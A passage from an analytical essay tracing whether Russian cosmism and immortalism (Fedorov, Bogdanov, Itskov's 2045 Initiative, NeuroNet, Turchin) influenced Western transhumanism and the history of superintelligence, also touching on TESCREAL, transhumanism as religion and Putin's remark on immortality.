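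Julian Huxley's views are weak evidence against Bernstein's argument. He believed there were limits to what humanity could achieve biologically and expected it to stay on Earth for a very long time.

Whether these men undermine Bernstein's date of the 1960s depends on what counts as immortality. If only a deathless or nearly deathless existence counts, a lifespan of three thousand years does not qualify, and Bernal is the only clear case of the three, which is not enough to establish a theme. But the same rule removes Bakhmetyev and Bogdanov from the Russian list. Simakova counts Bogdanov's blood exchanges as immortalism, and anyone who agrees with her should also count the long-lived descendants Haldane imagined. Under that broader definition, Britain starts to look as if it had its own immortalist theme in the 1920s, which would make Bernstein's date about forty years too late.

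Fedorov's book and *Red Star* were both in print well before *Daedalus*, so Russia came first. The British evidence therefore casts more doubt on Bernstein's date for the rest of the world than on Russian priority.

Bell and Taillandier also offer her some support, though they do not set out to test her claim. They cover only Britain and the United States and refer readers to her book for Russia. In their history, Fereidoun Esfandiary, the futurist who became FM-2030, is the first person to make abolishing death a central demand. In *Optimism One* (1970) and *UpWingers* (1973), he looked forward to immortality through medicine, genetic engineering and cryonics. Together with Robert Ettinger's manifesto for cryonics, published a few years earlier, these books put the start of an American immortalism at about the same time as Bernstein does.

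For transhumanism in the broader sense, however, the Cambridge scientists Haldane and Bernal have a strong claim to have drawn up the first programmes for redesigning human beings with modern biology and machinery. Their influence is also easier to trace than any Russian's. Arthur C. Clarke called Bernal's book the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made, and the transhumanist sociologist James Hughes has described transhumanists as Haldane's descendants.

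Haldane and Bernal admired the Soviet Union for its attempt to run society on scientific lines, but Bell and Taillandier do not trace their ideas about longevity to Fedorov or Tsiolkovsky.

### The claimed routes to California

Californians had little chance to read Fedorov until fairly late. As Simakova explains, his ideas reached the West slowly, often through references in the work of the philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev. Books about him came out in the late 1970s, and translations of his own writings followed in the 1990s. By then Ettinger had published his manifesto, Esfandiary had announced the end of mortality, and the Extropians had started their magazine.

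One suggested link runs from Russian laboratory research on anabiosis to American cryonics, which is technically similar and came later. The Nation observes that Russians studied suspension by freezing early on, while freezing the dead proved more popular in America, but this doesn't show that one led to the other. Ettinger credited a 1931 American science-fiction story, in which a professor's frozen corpse orbits the earth until machine-men revive his brain, and the French biologist Jean Rostand's research on preserving cells by cold. Bakhmetyev may have influenced one of these sources, but a historian would have to trace the connection.

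Another route runs through the Esalen Institute, a Californian retreat associated with the human potential movement. Rushkoff (2017), in *The Russians aren't coming to Silicon Valley, they're already here*, claims that Silicon Valley's technologists met the cosmists' intellectual descendants there in the 1980s, during a series of unofficial exchanges between Soviet and American citizens known as Track Two diplomacy. Rushkoff says he talked to people who attended, including the entrepreneur Robert Schwartz and Willis Harman of the Stanford Research Institute.

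His account establishes that Soviet and American visitors met and discussed science and spirituality, but he does not name a single Russian participant or say which cosmist text anyone discussed. The meetings took place in the 1980s, so they could have encouraged Californians who already hoped to live forever, but they came too late to have given Ettinger or Esfandiary the idea.

The French philosopher Michel Eltchaninoff compiles a longer list of connections in *Lenin Walked on the Moon*, published in English in 2023. In *Michel Eltchaninoff*, a review for the journal *Filozofia*, Mark Coeckelbergh (2025) praises the Russian chapters but finds the part on Western transhumanism "underdeveloped". The items he reports from the book vary greatly in value.

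Eltchaninoff points out that Ettinger was of Russian origin and that Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, was born in Russia. Neither fact shows what these men read. Eltchaninoff also includes Peter Thiel, who wants to defeat death and is interested in space, but this shows only a resemblance to earlier Russian ideas.

Other evidence is stronger. Elon Musk has quoted Tsiolkovsky, and Eltchaninoff finds references to cosmism in the work of Max More and Ray Kurzweil. A reference proves that a writer knew of the cosmists when he wrote it, but not that he got his ideas from them, since people who already hold a belief often look for predecessors. Giulio Prisco, the founder of a transhumanist group called the Turing Church, openly acknowledges the cosmists' influence, which is about as direct as such evidence can be. Simakova adds the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who named one of his books *A Cosmist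 Manifesto*. Cosmism has therefore influenced some transhumanists, but the documented cases are recent and concern people who joined a movement that already existed.

Similar techniques can also serve opposite purposes. The Californian company Ambrosia sold infusions of young people's blood, and reports that Thiel had considered them caused a minor scandal. Bogdanov had hoped for much the same physical benefit, but he wanted comrades to share their health with one another. Without a reader linking the two, the resemblance does not establish influence. Hagemeister notes that ideas like Tsiolkovsky's radiant humanity are "resurfacing" in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler, but he does not say that either man took them from Tsiolkovsky.

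Taylor Genovese has described the connection in two ways. In *Enchanted Biopolitics*, Genovese describes Fedorov's library lectures spinning outward "like a web" to inspire American techno-libertarians, among others. In *Dark Cosmism*, a doctoral dissertation on the afterlife of cosmism, Genovese (2023) instead writes of "elective affinities", the sociologist Max Weber's term for ideas that suit and reinforce one another without one simply causing the other. The evidence from Ettinger and Esfandiary's time fits the second description much better.

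The early borrowing that historians can document went from west to east. Tsiolkovsky owned Russian editions of the German biologist Ernst Haeckel's work, and Siddiqi finds that he took many of his ideas about living matter from Haeckel and the German philosopher Gustav Fechner. Tsiolkovsky also drew on Helena Blavatsky's occult writings, and he said that Verne had set him thinking about rockets.

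## What does this change in the history of mind uploading and superintelligence?

### The 2045 Initiative

Russians were still borrowing from abroad in 2012, when the media entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov publicly launched the 2045 Initiative, a plan to move human minds into artificial bodies. The year in its name almost certainly came from America. According to Robohub's *Global Future 2045 takes a hard look at today* (2013), Ray Kurzweil predicts the Singularity for 2045, and he gave a keynote at the congress Itskov sponsored in New York in June 2013.

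The initiative had four stages. In Avatar A, people would control robots by thought. UPI (2013) reported that Itskov's team expected someone to mentally "occupy" an android and feel some sensation through it by 2020. In Avatar B, due by 2025, surgeons would transplant a living brain and part of the spinal cord into an android that kept them alive. In Avatar C, scientists would move a person's mind into an artificial brain. The initiative's video *2045*, posted on Singularity Weblog, dates the first successful transfer to 2035. In the last stage, people would give up solid bodies and live on as something like holograms.

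Avatars B and C rest on different ideas of what a person is. Avatar B transplants the brain, and most people would probably agree that the person goes with it. Avatar C leaves the brain behind, so the person has to be something separable from it, which Fortune's *How would you like to invest in immortality* (2013) describes as memories, personality and everything else that makes up the self. Anyone who thinks a copy of these would be a new person with someone else's memories could welcome Avatar B and still regard Avatar C as death.

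Itskov had planned to show the 2013 congress a robotic copy of his head, but according to Robohub's *Dreaming of robot avitars*, the organisers seemed to stall for time and never unveiled it. Vice's *Dmitry Itskov's immortal robots hit the big stage in name only* reported that most of the audience still took a future in android bodies for granted. Researchers elsewhere have since given a few paralysed people brain implants that let them move robotic arms and feel touch through them, which achieves part of Avatar A. But no one had put a human brain into a robot by the end of 2025.

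Itskov told the congress that people should improve life for all humanity whether or not anyone reached immortality by 2045. But when he needed money, he wrote to the 1,266 people on the Forbes list of billionaires. Popular Science's *Billionaires* (2012) describes the letter as an offer of immortality to the world's richest people. Such an offer differs greatly from Fedorov's demand that everyone be resurrected together.

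### NeuroNet's merged mind

Pavel Luksha, who teaches at a Moscow business school, and the entrepreneur Timur Shchukin first worked with Itskov and later founded the Russian NeuroNet group. They want to connect human brains directly through neural interfaces so that people can solve problems together without the misunderstandings of speech. Russia's Presidential Council has funded the project, according to The Nation.

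Luksha expects "a true collective consciousness" in which the borders between people's selves disappear. He told Bernstein that Tsiolkovsky's vision of a radiant humanity had inspired him. *Neuroweb Roadmap*, a slide deck on the website LittleSis, puts digital copies of an individual's memories under "Transhumanist Vision 1.0" and the move to a collective level under "Vision 2.0".

The group admits its plan has dangers. People could no longer hide a tactless thought, children might never learn to read, and hackers could steal the contents of a brain. Companies and governments could also use the network for mind control, which Bernstein finds especially alarming because the Russian state is paying for the work and has jailed people for Facebook posts. Luksha thinks humanity has little to lose, since it will either "break through" or go extinct.

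Neither he nor Shchukin is formally an immortalist. Bernstein told Kuchinov that they care about the survival of humanity as a whole, while the transhumanists want each unique person to exist forever. That is why she calls the atheist transhumanists' rejection of the merged mind "very Christian".

Bernstein's explanation fits a country where, as she says, technological immortalism grew mostly out of modernised Christianity. But an atheist could also refuse to merge for the simpler reason that it is hard to say any particular person has survived if nobody can tell whose thoughts are whose.

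Californians seem to share this attachment to the individual. In *Big tech's futile attempt to kill death*, Smith-Ruiu (2025) traces Silicon Valley's idea of the person to John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who located the self in consciousness. "They do not want to be remembered; they want to be remembering," he writes of its immortalists. Locke was a Christian who wanted to explain how God could judge the same person after the resurrection, so Bernstein may well be right about the idea's religious roots. If so, Moscow's transhumanists share those roots with California's, and the label "collectivist" fits the Muscovites even less well. The merged mind is not peculiarly Russian either, since Bernal imagined one in 1929.

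### The person as an archive

Bernstein (2019), in *Life, unlimited*, describes Russians who try to overcome death by combining Fedorov's ideas with information technology. Fedorov imagined a museum that would leave nobody out, in which everyone would archive their own life and their ancestors' lives. Ordinary museums and archives have to choose what to keep, and he regarded this selection as a kind of violence.

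Some transhumanists now record themselves constantly and wear body cameras. Others speculate about collecting genetic data and using it to restore the dead. Bernstein concludes that they are redefining the self as an archive of a genome, memories, records and the brain's electrical impulses. Some of them hope to survive in virtual spaces until something better becomes available.

Deciding what belongs in such an archive is difficult, as Bernstein saw at a celebration of Fedorov's birthday. A man there begged Anastasia Gacheva, who runs the Fedorov Museum-Library, to save papers he kept in a garage that was about to be demolished. They went to see it after dark. Bags of paper filled the garage from floor to ceiling, and he said he slept on top of them. The bags held old catalogues from exhibitions of technological innovations, and the same material was on the internet. He called the catalogues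 the real embodiment of the common cause. The museum had no room for them, but Gacheva feared what a refusal would do to him, so she promised to think of something.

Digital storage removes the problem of space but doesn't bring anyone back. Alexey Turchin, who founded a project called Digital Immortality Now, wrote a paper on what he calls indirect mind uploading. In it, he proposes that people record as much about themselves as they can, so that a future superintelligent AI can reconstruct them. He accepts that this would be immortality only if a good enough copy counts as the same person.

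Until someone builds such an AI, the archive mainly serves the people left behind. Smith-Ruiu describes a similar object among the Sakha of north-eastern Siberia, a carved wooden figure called a tüktüïe. After a ritual at the time of death, relatives treat the figure as alive and as continuing the dead person's identity, but no one claims that the dead person sees the world from inside it. The mother who messages an AI imitation of her son, a KrioRus patient, is doing something closer to this than to uploading.

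Recording the dead is not unusual outside Russia either. Farman notes that many technology companies and start-ups now discuss keeping people's profiles and conversations going after death. Fedorov's demand that the archive include everyone is the distinctively Russian part.

### Who thought of superintelligence?

Bernstein has studied mind uploading since at least 2015, when she published an article covering plans to build robotic bodies for "consciousness transfer", but she has published almost nothing about superintelligence. Her April 2026 curriculum vitae lists no publication or talk with AI in its title, and her next book is about Pleistocene Park, an attempt to restore an Ice Age landscape in the Siberian Arctic. She mentioned the Singularity to Kuchinov only in passing, as one of the radical transformations that immortalists hope for. Any claim about what Russia contributed to the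 history of superintelligence is therefore an inference from her work.

The usual history centres on an argument published in 1965 by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the war. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to what he called an intelligence explosion. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey of speculation about AI, starts the story earlier, with the Hungarian-born mathematician John von Neumann, who considered runaway machine intelligence in the mid-1940s and rejected it.

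California became part of this history later, in 1993, with Vinge, who taught in San Diego. Hans Moravec took his doctorate at Stanford but spent most of his career in Pittsburgh, where he wrote *Mind Children* (1988). In that book, a robot surgeon replaces a patient's brain layer by layer with a computer simulation. Kurzweil worked mainly in Massachusetts before he joined Google. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who grew up in Chicago, co-founded an institute in 2000 to build a self-improving AI. By the time he moved it to the San Francisco Bay Area, he was warning that such a machine could destroy humanity.

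Even leaving Russia aside, a history of superintelligence that begins in Silicon Valley is wrong, because Good's argument is British. Vinge's version of it came from California, as did, later, much of the money and many of the believers. Nick Bostrom was born in Sweden, which has little other part in this history, but he wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) at Oxford. *Letter from Utopia*, an interview about the book, introduces him as founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute there.

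None of the Russian immortalists discussed so far appears to have proposed a machine that improves its own intelligence. e-flux lists four people as cosmists: Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky, Bogdanov and Alexander Chizhevsky, who studied the effect of sunspots on political behaviour. Tsiolkovsky's endlessly advancing intelligence was human. Bogdanov wrote a general science of organisation that later readers have compared to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, but it doesn't contain Good's argument.

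The nearest Russian match to Good's argument comes from outside the immortalist tradition. In his 1961 lecture "Automata and Life", four years before Good's paper, the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov asked whether self-reproducing machines could evolve into substantially better ones, and he saw no objection in principle. But he had in mind something like evolution, in which improvement builds up over generations, while Good's machine would use its own intelligence to design a successor. Von Neumann had also worked on self-reproducing machines before Kolmogorov. Soviet cybernetics is still the best place to look for an independent Russian version of Good's argument, and it has little to do with Fedorov.

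The two histories overlap on mind uploading. Bostrom treats copying a human brain into a computer as one possible route to superintelligence, because the copy could run faster than the original or be duplicated many times. Itskov wanted uploading so that people would survive. Turchin reverses Bostrom's order and wants superintelligence first, as a means of bringing people back. He shares Fedorov's hope of resurrecting the dead through science, but the idea of superintelligence he relies on comes from the British and American tradition.

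### Two kinds of cosmism

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a different genealogy in 2024. They attribute companies' efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a bundle of ideologies they call TESCREAL. AGI is a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism (the LessWrong movement), effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks). Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and argue that its ideal of a superior being survives in the pursuit of AGI.

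The "C" in TESCREAL refers to the modern cosmism of Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence". His *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) lists convictions, mostly drafted by Giulio Prisco, that humans will merge with technology, build sentient AI, upload their minds, spread to the stars and resurrect the dead by copying them into the future. Fedorov also hoped to resurrect the dead, but he thought everyone had a duty to take part, whereas Goertzel's cosmists upload themselves only if they choose to. Fedorov also wanted his ancestors' bodies back and had no plan to run their minds on a computer.

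Genovese uses "cosmists" in yet another sense, for American billionaires who want private, individualistic settlements in space where they can retreat from everyone else. In texts about AI, "cosmism" often means nearly the opposite of Fedorov's common cause.

Critics object that Gebru and Torres group together people who disagree. In 2023, after Torres began using the acronym TESCREAL, the sociologist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already complained that it made a conspiracy out of overlapping ideas and ignored the left-wing people who hold some of them. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview with Torres, Sirius asks whether many people believe the whole bundle of ideas. Some Rationalists want to stop superintelligence from being developed, while other people grouped under the acronym are trying to build it.

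Gebru and Torres can reply that both camps accept the same story about the future. An essay for the Social Science Research Council makes a similar point, describing optimists who expect the Singularity to bring abundance and "doomers" who expect it to end badly. There is also good evidence that some of these groups had personal contact. For example, Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. Such contacts can show how ideas passed between groups, but they don't show that every member holds the same beliefs or that eugenics motivates the engineers.

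The acronym is very weak evidence of Russian influence, because Goertzel adopted a Russian label in 2010, long after Good, Vinge and Moravec had set out the ideas about machines he applied it to.

### Is transhumanism a religion?

Scholars who call transhumanism a religion have a good case, and it is strongest for the Singularity. Believers expect a sudden event that will divide history in two, defeat death and give people new bodies in a transformed world. They also expect a being far wiser than any human to either save or destroy them. The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci has argued that Moravec and Kurzweil repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which a perfect world replaces a corrupt one and the faithful receive purified bodies. Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* presents contributors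 who examine AI and mind uploading in similar terms. Grba reports a mocking version of the comparison, "the rapture of the geeks".

The resemblance extends to behaviour. In a review of Aleks Krotoski's book *The Immortalists*, Smith-Ruiu describes sermons and merchandise around Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur who obsessively tracks his body in the hope of not dying. Smith-Ruiu compares the fasting and the shots of olive oil to the rituals of a new church.

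Bernstein's objection that the label is too coarse for Russia is somewhat persuasive, because if the Orthodox Christians and the atheists both belong to one new religion, it is hard to say what they are arguing about. The Fedorovians also reject the related word "utopia". "This is not a utopia—this is a project," Gacheva says.

Bernstein accepts the concept of secular eschatology but objects to using it as a complete description of transhumanism. She uses it herself for nineteenth-century fears that the universe would run down and die, and in 2022 she published an essay with "Secular Eschatologies" in its title. She comes close to the scholars she criticises when she finds a Christian basis for the atheists' dislike of NeuroNet. But she traces only one belief, that each person is unique and should last for ever, to a Christian source, and people can hold a belief with a religious origin without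 belonging to a religion.

This seems to be the better approach for Moscow. The religious reading fits the American Singularity more closely, because the apocalyptic story is the main thing its believers have in common. Neither reading can settle whether machines will improve themselves, because that depends on what computers can do, not on whether the prediction resembles the Book of Revelation.

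### Immortality and the Kremlin

On 3 September 2025, a microphone picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping talking about long life as they walked to a military parade in Beijing. Xi said that people might soon live to 150 (Troianovski and Buckley, *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants*). In The Moscow Times' version (*Putin and Xi Caught on Hot Mic Discussing Longevity and 'Immortality'*, 2025), Putin replied through an interpreter that doctors would be able to transplant organs continuously and that people could "even achieve immortality".

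The remark alone is weak evidence of anything. A commentator in The Spectator Australia thought that most Russians were treating the story as a joke and that Xi had also sounded rather light-hearted. The biology is also doubtful, because ageing affects the whole body and replacing one organ after another is unlikely to stop it (Semafor, *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment*, 2025).

According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by The Currency, Putin seemed to have in mind a longevity programme that the Kremlin supports and that now ranks among the country's most prominent scientific efforts. The report compares his interest in anti-ageing research with that of Jeff Bezos, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel, but in Russia the work is a state priority.

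State funding need not have the egalitarian purpose that KrioRus's cryonicists had in mind, and it doesn't by itself make Russian immortalism collective in Fedorov's sense, because a state can pay for research that benefits only a few people. Continuous transplants would be especially hard to share, since each new organ has to come from a donor or a laboratory, and Putin didn't say in his overheard remark who would get them. Itskov's letter to the billionaires shows that private Russian projects needn't be collective either.

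Bernstein told Kuchinov that fellow anthropologists sometimes describe immortalism as a conservative ideology, a way to preserve the existing order forever. Her research doesn't support this, because the activists she met wanted to transform both themselves and the world. But the cryonicists and Fedorovians she studied had very little power. The conversation a microphone picked up between Putin and Xi, both 72 at the time, fits her colleagues' description much better.
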